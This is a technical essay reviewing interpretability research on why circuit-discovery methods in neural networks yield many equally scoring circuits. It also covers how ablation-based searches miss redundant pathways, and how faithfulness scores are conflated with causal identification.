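Resampling ablation also inserts values from another input, but it does so to disable everything outside the circuit, and the circuit passes if the model still shows the behaviour. In an interchange, the proposed explanation has to predict how the inserted value affects the output.

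Two interchanges on A are enough to settle the two-pathway example:

- The base input is 0 and the source input is 1. Moving A's value across changes Y to 1. {A} and {A, B} predict this, but {B} predicts 0.
- The base input is 1 and the source input is 0. Moving A's value across leaves Y at 1, because B is still 1. {B} and {A, B} predict this, but {A} predicts 0.

We could choose these interchanges because we already knew about both pathways. In a large network, a second pathway may be active only in some contexts. Suppose B copies X in questions but outputs 0 in statements. If every base and source prompt is a statement, B is always 0, and {A} predicts every interchange correctly. A single question with X = 1 would expose the error, but the experimenter would need a reason to try one.

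Interchange tests score one hypothesis at a time, so two incompatible explanations can both get perfect scores. The experimenter must also decide which part of an activation corresponds to which variable in the explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites results in which a flexible enough search for that correspondence succeeded even in networks with random weights.

### Every circuit in a small network

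Méloux and colleagues trained a network small enough for them to test every circuit. It had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output, and it learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. They ran each subgraph without the other nodes and edges and found 85 perfect circuits, meaning circuits that gave the right answer on all the validation data.

They then tried to interpret these circuits by working forward layer by layer and looking for logic gates, such as AND or OR, whose values fitted each neuron's activations. The perfect circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

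They also worked in the opposite direction, choosing two algorithms that compute XOR and searching the network for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 ways to map an algorithm onto the network's neurons that passed every intervention, including some for each algorithm. Passing every intervention therefore didn't establish which algorithm the network used or which neurons computed it.

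The 85 circuits aren't necessarily 85 separate mechanisms, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single edge, and a circuit only had to give the right answer, not reproduce the network's exact output. The two algorithms are stronger evidence of separate mechanisms because they describe different intermediate steps.

Méloux and colleagues trained more networks on various logic gates, varying the size of each hidden layer from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 in the smallest networks to 910,000 in the largest, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2 per cent had exactly one placement. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the researchers only examined circuits that left out at least 30 per cent of the components.

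Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* reports that in similar networks, wider hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, while training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly associated with uniqueness. A language model has far more capacity than these networks but also performs far more tasks, so we cannot infer from these results how many equivalent circuits to expect in one.

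Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that classifies handwritten zeros and ones. They couldn't enumerate circuits in its early layers, which contain hundreds of nodes, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its small final layers. Any working circuit in the early layers could continue through any of these, so the full classifier has either no working circuit or at least 3,209.

### Two circuits for the IOI task

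GPT-2 small has too many subgraphs to enumerate, so Chen and colleagues ran a targeted search for alternative circuits. They started from DiscoGP, a method that gives each edge e an adjustable number l_e. The logistic function σ converts l_e into a value between 0 and 1 that represents how strongly the search favours keeping the edge. The search adjusts these numbers together to reduce a loss, which is higher when the circuit does the task badly, when it keeps many edges, or when the rest of the model can still do the task.

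Once they had a first circuit R, they searched again with an extra penalty:

(λ / |E|) · sum over all edges e in R of σ(l_e)

Here |E| is the number of edges in the network and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The second search now avoids reusing an edge from R unless the edge's benefit outweighs the penalty.

For IOI, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test sentence. They shared 96 of the 2,351 edges that appeared in either, an overlap of 4.1 per cent. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, although two random circuits of these sizes would share only about 46 edges. On eight other benchmark tasks, the paired circuits had accuracies between 91 and 100 per cent and overlaps between 5 and 11 per cent.

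The circuits ran under zero ablation, so they could not both rely on the same background signals from the rest of the network. But each circuit ran with more than 96 per cent of the edges silent, which never happens in the intact network. The search optimised the circuits for those conditions, so they may solve the task in a way that the network normally does not.

Accuracy is also a lenient criterion. A circuit that scores "Mary" only slightly above "John" counts as correct, even if the full network scores "Mary" far above "John". Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning, another search method, from different random starting points. When they optimised only for the right name, the two least similar IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4 per cent. When they optimised for the network's whole distribution over next words, using KL divergence, the lowest overlap was 34 per cent. Requiring closer agreement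 with the full network seems to exclude many alternative circuits, but not all.

### Is there a common core?

Chen and colleagues interpret their circuits as alternative mechanisms that are all active during normal operation. The circuits are not quite like the pathways in the two-pathway network, however, where removing A leaves B intact and the output unchanged. Removing the first IOI circuit from GPT-2 small leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but accuracy falls to 46 per cent, slightly worse than guessing between the two names. The second circuit evidently cannot take over, either because it needs some of the 96 shared edges or because the rest of the network interferes with it.

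Further results suggest that shared edges matter. Chen and colleagues ran the penalised search 20 times. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They present this as evidence against a common core, but 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the 11 edges alone are enough to get more than 90 per cent of IOI sentences right.

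Three of the 11 edges alone give 86.7 per cent accuracy. They form a chain from the token input to the first MLP, then to an attention head near the end of the network, and then to the output. Cutting any one of them in the full network left accuracy at 99.8 per cent or higher, while cutting any two lowered it to about 31 per cent. When Chen and colleagues barred the search from using all three, it found no circuit that did the whole IOI task well. When they treated each of the two possible name orders as a separate task, the search did find good circuits for both.

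They conclude that no component is indispensable. This is correct for each edge on its own, but the three edges together look close to indispensable for circuits of this kind when the IOI task includes both name orders, as researchers usually define it. The evidence supports the claim that these edges belong to the core of IOI circuits under zero ablation much better than it supports the claim that either circuit of more than 1,000 edges is the mechanism.

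Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the output. There are so many sets of edges that some very different sets must have nearly equal totals. Small differences in the totals need not change the answer, because a top word that leads by γ stays first if the circuit shifts each word's score by less than γ/2. The argument assumes that the effects of edges add approximately linearly and that the circuit's output stays close to the network's. Linearity is plausible for small changes, but much less so when a circuit silences nearly the whole network.

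### Seven choices an analyst has to make

Researchers can get different circuits without deliberately searching for alternatives. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small while varying seven choices:

- the search objective
- the ablation
- the kind of corrupted prompt
- the evaluation metric
- the threshold that determines the circuit's size
- the prompt format
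- the sample of prompts

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. The others failed to meet the rule for choosing a circuit size. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 per cent.

Mahale wanted to know whether circuits could serve as evidence under the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how their systems work. Mahale used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers containing most of it. The two statements differed in 73 per cent of pairs of circuits. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to the early layers, and the second most common to the late layers.

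The 4 per cent figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Mahale's counts imply that in about 47 per cent of pairs, one circuit had at least 25 times as many edges as the other. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 4 per cent, even if the larger circuit contains the smaller one. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for random circuits of equal size, so the discovered circuits were more stable than random ones.

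This is still a lot of disagreement about which part of the network is responsible, and standardising one choice would not remove it. The evaluation metric influenced the statements most, but Mahale found that even among circuits chosen with the same metric, the statements differed in 59 per cent of pairs. This figure again includes circuits of different sizes.

Mahale studied one model and one task, and the results might differ for others. The combinations also test different claims. A circuit found with zero ablation can differ from one found with resampling because the two ablations remove different things, rather than because two circuits score equally well on the same test. The XOR circuits and the pairs from Chen and colleagues are more direct evidence against uniqueness, because the circuits in each set all satisfied the same criterion. Mahale's results are better evidence of how much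 a reported circuit depends on the researcher's settings.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different edges may carry out the same computation. Nodes A and B in the two-pathway network do the same thing, so someone who studied either one would be right to say that the network copies its input. They could be wrong only about where the copying happens.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this possibility on a copying task. Each prompt contains a series of unrelated words and then repeats the first five, and the model has to supply the word that followed them the first time. They drew the words from four bands, grouped by frequency in the training data, and added a mixed control condition. They ran the search method ACDC three times in each of the five conditions on five language models from the Pythia family, which gave 75 circuits.

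The circuits differed between frequency bands, but the differences seem to reflect little specialisation for rare or common words. Circuits from different bands had average overlaps between 37 and 76 per cent, depending on the model, and many edges appeared in only one condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues added these edges to the ones shared by all conditions and tested the result on every band. The accuracy gain on other bands was 81 to 97 per cent of the gain on the edges' own band. In the four larger models, the edges that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy.

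Repeating the search within one band also changed the circuit without changing how well it worked. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 per cent of the edges appeared in all three runs, but a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test prompts as on those from its own run.

The researchers also ran interchange interventions that did not depend on the discovered circuits. They took the internal state at the end of a prompt from one band and inserted it into a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output followed the source prompt at least 94 per cent of the time, and the rate was nearly the same when both prompts came from the same band. They use the term phantom specialization for this pattern, in which the circuits look specialised even though the computation does not differ between bands.

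To check whether these tests can detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy a word from the prompt or answer from a table it had memorised. In six models, separate ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79 per cent, compared with 21 per cent for circuits for different rules. The edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when the separation is this clear.

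This is strong evidence that low overlap alone does not establish separate mechanisms, but it covers a narrow range of cases. The main task was simple copying, with a smaller replication on subject–verb agreement, and there was little reason to expect a different copying mechanism for rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues also leave open whether the models contain several independent pathways. Their results support a claim about the shared computation, but are evidence against treating every edge in a single circuit as part of that computation.

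Overlap also depends on the units that make up the circuit. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of five language models, found that circuits built from whole components varied little between examples of a task. They also varied little between unrelated tasks, because they mostly contained the same MLPs. Circuits built from single neurons differed both between tasks and between examples of the same task. Two circuits with few edges in common may therefore still share many components.

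### Do the circuits make the same mistakes?

Mahale considered the possibility that the many IOI circuits were versions of one mechanism. If so, they should tend to get the same sentences right and the same sentences wrong. Mahale measured this with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two circuits with these accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected. The circuits agreed on 60.3 per cent of sentences, and the expected agreement was about 59.7 per cent. This gave a κ of 0.015, and Mahale concluded that the circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

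This is a serious answer to the one-mechanism reply because it compares what circuits do instead of which edges they contain. But many of the circuits did not do the task. A third of them had only 10 edges, and the smallest circuits were right about half the time. Disagreement between circuits that can't do the task is weak evidence about how many mechanisms can.

The largest circuits were about 95 per cent accurate, and κ was still below 0.05. But at that accuracy, κ can be low even when circuits work in the same way. If one circuit gets every sentence right and the other makes any mistakes, κ is exactly 0.

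The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the search method and its settings fixed, and nearly all their circuits retained at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Mahale varied the settings and included circuits that worked poorly. A better way to test the disagreement would be to use Mahale's range of settings, keep only the circuits that work, and apply the transfer and interchange tests to them.

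### What more data can fix

A larger sample cannot resolve the ambiguity in the two-pathway network, just as it cannot in the example of the two numbers that add up to 10. Two runs, one with X = 0 and one with X = 1, already provide all the information we can get from the usual score.

Circuits also vary because researchers estimate the effects of edges from a limited set of prompts. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation by calculating the exact effect of ablating each edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was typically about half its mean. The standard error of the average would therefore be about 5 per cent of the mean with 100 independent prompts and 0.5 per cent with 10,000. With EAP, a fast approximation, the standard deviation often exceeded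 the mean. In those cases, the same precision would take at least four times as many prompts.

Small errors in estimated effects can change a circuit when the search keeps only the edges with the largest effects. If two edges have true effects of 0.50 and 0.49 and only one fits, a different sample of prompts may reverse their estimated order. Enough data would settle which edge belongs in the circuit under that rule.

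To see how much circuits change in practice, Méloux and colleagues created 100 new datasets by sampling prompts from the original dataset with replacement (bootstrapping) and repeated the search on each. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the circuits was 56 per cent. It was about 80 per cent when they instead paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. On average, the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full network on 44 per cent of inputs, so many of them were not high-scoring.

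Using more prompts does not remove differences caused by the method. On the Greater-Than task in a Llama 3.2 model with about a billion parameters, two settings of the same search method gave circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges but had similar error rates (0.20 and 0.19). In Mahale's experiment, the sample of prompts barely affected how often the statements differed, so the disagreement came mainly from the other choices.

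Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples exceeds 80 per cent. This is a useful check on sampling error, but a stable circuit need not be unique. Suppose a search removes any node the two-pathway network can do without, and always tries A first. It removes A, because B is sufficient, and then has to keep B. It will return {B} on every dataset, while a search that tries B first will always return {A}.

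Chen and colleagues found this kind of dependence in ACDC, which also removes edges one after another. They changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. The IOI circuits had about 353 edges on average, but only 174 edges appeared in all of them.

### Does an explanation need to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good if it helps people predict and control a system, even if other explanations do so equally well. They give the example of the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Few physicists would reject either formulation because the other exists.

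They also describe a dispute over a method for locating an algorithm's variables in a network's activations. Critics argued that the method's interventions might activate pathways that are dormant in normal use, so its explanations could misrepresent the mechanism. Defenders replied, among other things, that the explanations still let researchers predict and manipulate the network. The two sides were partly judging the method against different goals.

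The pragmatic view is clearly right for some purposes, such as predicting the output of the two-pathway network, where monitoring either A or B is enough. But someone who wants to control the network needs to know about both. If they trust the perfect score of {A} and switch A off to stop the network from outputting 1, they will fail, because B still works. The comparison with physics also fails here, because the two formulations of mechanics make the same predictions, whereas {A} and {B} predict different outputs when we set A to 1.

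Rival circuits therefore remain a problem even if we judge explanations by prediction and control. Fewer explanations pass as we require them to predict more interventions. In the two-pathway network, only {A, B} predicts every intervention on a single node.

On a realist view, a network implements one particular algorithm, and the researcher's job is to find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* favours pragmatism but argues that realists need identification even more, because their evidence has to single out the true algorithm. Pragmatists can choose which questions an explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation to allow, and how to measure error. Once they have chosen, which explanations are best depends on the network, and the researcher should report all of them if several are tied.

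Researchers usually break ties by choosing the simpler explanation, which is reasonable when it predicts everything the more complex one does. Méloux and colleagues question whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it needs one more node. In their experiments, selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation.

The number of alternative circuits a researcher has to rule out depends on how the circuit will be used. A circuit that tracks the network's output on ordinary prompts may be enough for detecting a behaviour on those prompts. A researcher who plans to remove the behaviour by deleting the circuit should test the deletion in the full network, with every other pathway left running.

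## Where a circuit search does rely on the causal assumption

Causal faithfulness allows a researcher to infer from an independence that an arrow is missing. In a trained network, researchers don't have to infer the arrows, because the architecture specifies them. McGrath and colleagues describe this as almost the opposite of ordinary causal analysis: we know the causal model with certainty, down to single parameters, and can read or change any variable, but we don't know what most of the variables mean. If the cancelling model with coefficients 2, 3 and −6 were part of a network, we could look up the −6. Scoring a circuit doesn't need the assumption either, because the experimenter measures the output directly.

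A circuit search has to discard nearly all of the network's edges, so it needs a rule for deciding which ones don't matter. Some methods discard an edge when a regression gives it a coefficient of zero, and others when ablating it has no effect. Both rules treat a zero result as evidence that the edge plays no part, which requires an assumption much like causal faithfulness.

### Searching recorded activations

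Ablating edges one by one is slow, especially if the nodes are features, of which a single layer can have tens of thousands. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, propose a method called CircuitLasso that uses only recorded activations:

1. Run the network on clean and corrupted prompts, and record each component's activation, averaged over the tokens of the prompt.
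2. Put the components in the order in which the network computes them, with earlier layers first and attention before the MLP within a layer.
3. For each component j, find the coefficients a_ij on the earlier components i that minimise

   sum over prompts of (x_j − sum over i of a_ij·x_i)² + λ · sum over i of |a_ij|.

4. Draw an edge from i to j wherever a_ij is not zero.

The second term in step 3 penalizes every coefficient and sets weak ones to exactly zero. Suppose there is only one earlier component, scaled so that its squared activations add up to 1, and ordinary regression gives it a coefficient of size b. The regression in step 3, known as the Lasso, shrinks that size to b − λ/2, or to zero if b is smaller than λ/2.

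The fixed order protects CircuitLasso from the cancellation that caused PC's error when it tested X and Z for independence without conditioning on Y. CircuitLasso regresses Z on X and Y together, so with a small λ it would find coefficients close to −6 and 3 and keep both arrows.

Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a collection of small transformers with known circuits. They used its 16 main synthetic cases and an IOI case, and counted the edges on which the recovered circuit differed from the true one.

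| Method | Wrong edges per case | Seconds per case |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 |

The linear version is therefore about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. But 81 per cent of its errors on the synthetic cases were missed edges, an average of 1.90 per case. The true circuits in those cases have 3.3 edges on average, so the linear version missed more than half of the true edges, while EAP-IG missed about half.

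Yin and colleagues consider spurious edges a worse error in practice than missing ones. That seems right for someone who wants a short list of places to look, but it is wrong for someone who wants to conclude that a component plays no part in a behaviour, because that conclusion depends on which edges are absent.

In three cases the linear version missed edges that EAP-IG found, and in all three the nonlinear version did as well as EAP-IG, so some of the missed edges probably carried dependences that a linear regression cannot capture. This can't be the main explanation, though, since EAP-IG missed nearly as many edges overall.

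### "Generically nonzero" coefficients

Yin and colleagues say they do not rely on theorems guaranteeing that the method identifies the right graph. Those theorems require that no relevant variable is missing, the noise is independent, and the equations have the right form. None of these conditions holds exactly in a transformer. Yin and colleagues describe the regression as a surrogate for the network's computation and its output as a sparse summary of the strongest dependencies.

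They still need a reason to think that the summary will include the real dependencies. They argue that when a dependency exists in the network, its linear coefficient is "generically nonzero", meaning nonzero for all parameter values except a negligible set. This is the measure-zero argument again. It also plays the same role as causal faithfulness, because we can conclude from a zero coefficient that there is no dependency only if real dependencies give nonzero coefficients.

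The premise is weaker than full causal faithfulness because it concerns one coefficient for each pair of components rather than every possible conditioning set. It can still fail, as in the hallway with two switches, where the lamp depends on both switches but a linear regression gives each a coefficient of zero. Even if every real dependency has a nonzero coefficient, the Lasso sets small coefficients to zero, so the method needs the coefficients of real dependencies to be above a threshold. PC similarly needs the strong version of causal faithfulness to work reliably on finite samples.

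### Determinism

The measure-zero argument has a deeper problem, which is that a network has no noise. Suppose we record the input X, a component A that the network computes from X, and a component B that it computes from A. Once we know X, A and B are both constants, and a constant is independent of everything, so A and B are independent given X. But an arrow runs from A to B, so X does not d-separate them, and causal faithfulness fails.

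This failure occurs for every setting of the weights, so we can't dismiss it as a coincidence with probability zero.

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, an essay on choosing between circuits, concludes that no causal graph is faithful to a network's activations. In the chain X → A → B, B is independent of A given X and of X given A. A causally faithful graph therefore couldn't have any arrows to or from B, which would make B independent of the input. But B does vary with the input, so no such graph exists. The essay suggests using factored space models, a different framework for causality, to handle deterministic relations.

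CircuitLasso avoids the extreme case by leaving the prompt out of the regression and using the variation in activations from prompt to prompt. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the network is deterministic, and they interpret the leftover error in each equation as what a linear formula fails to capture, not as noise.

A milder form of the problem remains, because components can duplicate one another. Suppose A and B carry the same signal on every prompt, and Y = A + B. Coefficients of 2 and 0, 1 and 1, or 0 and 2 all predict Y perfectly. The penalty is 2λ in each case, so it doesn't favour any of them. If the software returns 2 and 0, the edge from B disappears, even though the network uses it. More prompts would not help if A and B match on those too.

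Having too few prompts creates similar ties. In a case study on GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used 8,551 sentences and 32,768 features per layer. With more features than sentences, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and the penalty determines which set is selected.

Recorded activations can also produce false edges. In the same study, the method connected a feature for hunger and thirst to a later feature for words ending in "-self". Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentence.

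### Searching by ablation

An experimenter who ablates an edge needn't worry about spurious correlations of this kind, but still has to interpret a result of "no change", as the ACDC algorithm illustrates. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced the algorithm, which was designed to automate what researchers had been doing by hand.

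ACDC starts with the whole computation graph and works backwards from the output. At each component, it goes through the incoming edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with its value on a corrupted prompt. If the KL divergence from the full network rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC deletes the edge permanently. It runs all later tests on the reduced network.

ACDC often works well. On the Greater-Than task it kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. In Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying experiments, ACDC circuits kept between 79 and 99 per cent of the larger models' accuracy, while EAP-IG circuits of the same size kept between 2 and 15 per cent.

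Yin and colleagues compare ACDC to PC, which it closely resembles. PC deletes an edge when it finds an independence, and ACDC deletes one when it finds no effect. ACDC therefore needs its own version of the assumption, that ablating any edge with a role in the behaviour changes the output by more than the threshold τ. Conmy and colleagues found that they had to set τ very low for ACDC to recover the IOI heads that lower the right name's score.

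The assumption fails when another pathway compensates. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads each output 1 and an MLP computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where x and y are the heads' outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, so this is the two-pathway network in the form of a transformer. ACDC deletes whichever head it tests first and keeps the other. A method that ranked heads by gradients found neither, because with both heads on, a small change to either makes no difference.

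### Backup heads and the hydra effect

Compensation also happens in trained language models. In the IOI circuit, three heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once and were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers selected the eight with the most direct influence on the output after the ablation and named them backup name movers. Before the ablation, only four of the eight closely resembled name movers.

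In the intact network, the name movers do more than any other heads to raise the correct name's score directly. But by ACDC's rule, a 5 per cent drop would suggest that they hardly matter.

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups resulted from dropout, which makes networks more robust by switching off random parts of them during training. A year later, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They called it the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off.

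They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output adds to the score of the network's top answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when we ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be larger because ablation should also disrupt later layers that use the missing signal.

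Two responses accounted for the difference. A later attention layer contributed more than before, and late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's score, lowered it less. When a middle layer was ablated, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the loss. For example, if a middle layer adds 2.0 to the score directly, ablating it would lower the score by only about 0.6.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show what complete self-repair would look like. A component x copies the input u, and the output is y = x + f. The backup f is 0 as long as x equals u, and switches to u otherwise. In the intact model, x supplies the whole output. If we set x to 0, f supplies it instead, so y does not change. The backup contributes nothing until x fails, whereas in the cancelling models from causal discovery both routes are always active.

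Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, later found self-repair when they ablated single heads on ordinary text, across several model families and sizes. The repair was incomplete on average and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the network overcompensated, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

They also found that some of the apparent repair, possibly 30 per cent, comes from the normalisation step before the output. This step divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, S. Ablating a head usually shrinks the stream to a smaller size S′, which magnifies everything that remains. If nothing else responds, the change in the right word's score is

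(S/S′ − 1) · (original score) + (S/S′) · (change in the head's direct effect).

If the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21. The 2 per cent change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has taken over its function. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is unimportant, and also weak evidence that the network contains a backup.

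In causal discovery, Mazaheri and colleagues deal with compensation by holding the other variables fixed. We can do the same in a network by measuring direct effects, but this does not settle which edges belong in the circuit, because we already know that the edges exist and want to know whether they are responsible for the behaviour. For the name movers, the answer depends on whether "responsible" means that the intact network uses them or that it cannot produce the behaviour without them.

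### Causes that single tests miss

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) connects these findings to a long-standing problem in the philosophy of causation. In overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and the two rocks shatter it together. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so a test that removes one throw at a time would identify neither throw as a cause. In preemption, Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can. Mueller classes backup heads and the hydra effect as preemption.

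Mueller says that simple ablation would find the active cause and miss the backup. This is true only if the backup compensates only partly. If it compensated completely, ablating the active cause would not change the output, and the test would miss both causes.

Components can overdetermine an effect without being exact duplicates. Suppose two neurons each add 6 to the input of a logistic function, which levels off near 1. The output is almost exactly 1 with both active, 0.998 with one, and 0.5 with neither, so ablating only one neuron changes it by about 0.002. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share.

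Single tests can also miss a component because they only measure effects on the final output. Earlier researchers had found a circuit in Pythia-70m for continuing numbered lists, and it contained a feature for "the next item" with no incoming edges. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. In the new circuit, the model builds the feature in stages, from detectors for single numbers, to detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences. These components clearly have a role, but a search based on effects on the output can leave them out.

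Testing combinations of edges would catch more redundant causes, but GPT-2 small has about 528 million pairs of edges, and testing pairs would still miss a behaviour with three sufficient pathways. Mueller suggests activating inactive components as well as ablating active ones, which takes less compute than testing combinations. In the transformer with two heads, turning on either head while both are off changes the output from 0 to 1, so this test finds both.

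*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) builds a search on this idea. They looked for circuits by ablating edges in a normal run and by restoring them in a corrupted run. Restoring alone misses cases where a component needs two inputs at once, because restoring one of them does nothing. They classified edges that only the restoring search found as inputs to OR gates, where any one input is sufficient. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, removing one such edge barely changed the output, while removing two that led to the same component changed it more. They found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function. This is some evidence of overdetermination in a real, though small, language model.

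### Why the final score doesn't test the assumption

The circuit that ACDC returns from the two-head transformer has a perfect score, although the search wrongly treated the deleted head as irrelevant. Chen, Zhu and colleagues generalise this by proving that, in networks of idealised gates, the smallest circuit with the best possible circuit faithfulness includes just one input to each OR gate.

The score cannot reveal the mistake because the experimenter computes it with the deleted edges still ablated. It shows that the remaining edges are enough under that condition, but the assumption concerns what the deleted edges do when they are active. For ACDC, the score is also not a very independent test of the circuit, since the search deleted only edges whose removal kept the KL divergence low. Scoring the circuit on new prompts shows whether it works beyond the prompts used in the search, but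 the deleted edges are still ablated.

The score is more informative for CircuitLasso because its search does not use ablation. Yin and colleagues ablated features in GPT-2 small to test their circuits for judging whether sentences are grammatical, and the circuits did about as well as those from an intervention-based method. This is good evidence that the regression kept useful features, but it doesn't show that the features it dropped were unused, since some may duplicate features it kept.

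To test the assumption, an experimenter has to let the deleted part of the network run. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* gives an example from a toy network, where several subcircuits got perfect scores both when restored in a corrupted run and when corrupted in a normal run. Restoring and corrupting the rest of the network instead singled out one set of nodes, but circuits with those nodes and different edges still tied.

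## Stating what a faithfulness score supports

Suppose researchers find a circuit with a faithfulness of 0.9 and announce that they have identified the mechanism behind a behaviour. One way to reach that conclusion depends on the word "faithful":

1. The circuit is faithful.
2. In causal inference, faithfulness is one of the conditions that let researchers read causal structure off data.
3. So the researchers have identified the structure behind the behaviour.

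Both premises can be true. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) lists faithfulness among the common assumptions of causal discovery. But "faithfulness" means circuit faithfulness in premise 1 and causal faithfulness in premise 2, so the premises share no term and no conclusion follows from them.

The conclusion would be too strong even if "faithfulness" kept its causal meaning throughout, because the assumptions of causal discovery identify a causal graph only up to its Markov equivalence class.

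A more common argument doesn't involve causal discovery at all:

1. With the rest of the network ablated, the circuit reproduces the network's output.
2. So the circuit is the mechanism the network uses.

This also requires the premise that only the mechanism could reproduce the output. The premise is false in the two-pathway network, where {A} has a perfect score although the network also uses B.

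Some recent papers come close to this argument. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit paper, defines a circuit as "the small mechanism the model actually uses" and then judges a discovered circuit by whether it reproduces the behaviour under ablation. A user could easily assume that a circuit that passes the test also meets the definition. *Query Circuits* (2025) discusses cases where neither a circuit nor the rest of the network can reconstruct the full behaviour alone, and adds that "only the true underlying circuit does", which assumes there is exactly one such circuit.

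Hanna and colleagues claim, more modestly, that faithfulness is what justifies studying a circuit. Their claim leaves open whether the full network does the task the same way the circuit does.

### How common is the substitution?

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, call this move validation metric substitution. Authors report a score in support of a causal claim without stating the assumptions that would connect the two. Lin and Liu checked 10 well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders (models that split activations into features), causal abstraction and probing:

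- None had a section on identification assumptions. Six discussed some assumptions, and four stated none.
- None tested an assumption in a way that could have refuted it, although three included a partial sensitivity analysis.
- Five used a validation metric in place of identification assumptions, and three did so in part. The two that kept them apart were both mainly critiques of existing methods.

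One person did the coding, and Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so we can't infer from these figures how common the practice is in the field. Some of the codes are also debatable. In the IOI paper, Wang and colleagues introduced their completeness test because of parallel pathways, ran a search designed to make their circuit fail it, and reported that it did fail. Yet Lin and Liu record no falsifiability test for the paper and write that it never addressed the problem of parallel pathways. It is fair to criticize Wang and colleagues for not presenting completeness as an assumption behind a causal claim.

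In a follow-up on 30 papers, two people coded each paper independently. The table shows how often they agreed, with Cohen's kappa for each item.

| What they coded | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Type of causal claim | 80% | 0.56 |
| Whether the paper states its assumptions | 57% | 0.26 |
| Whether it includes a test that could refute them | 77% | 0.52 |
| Whether a metric replaces the assumptions | 77% | 0.43 |

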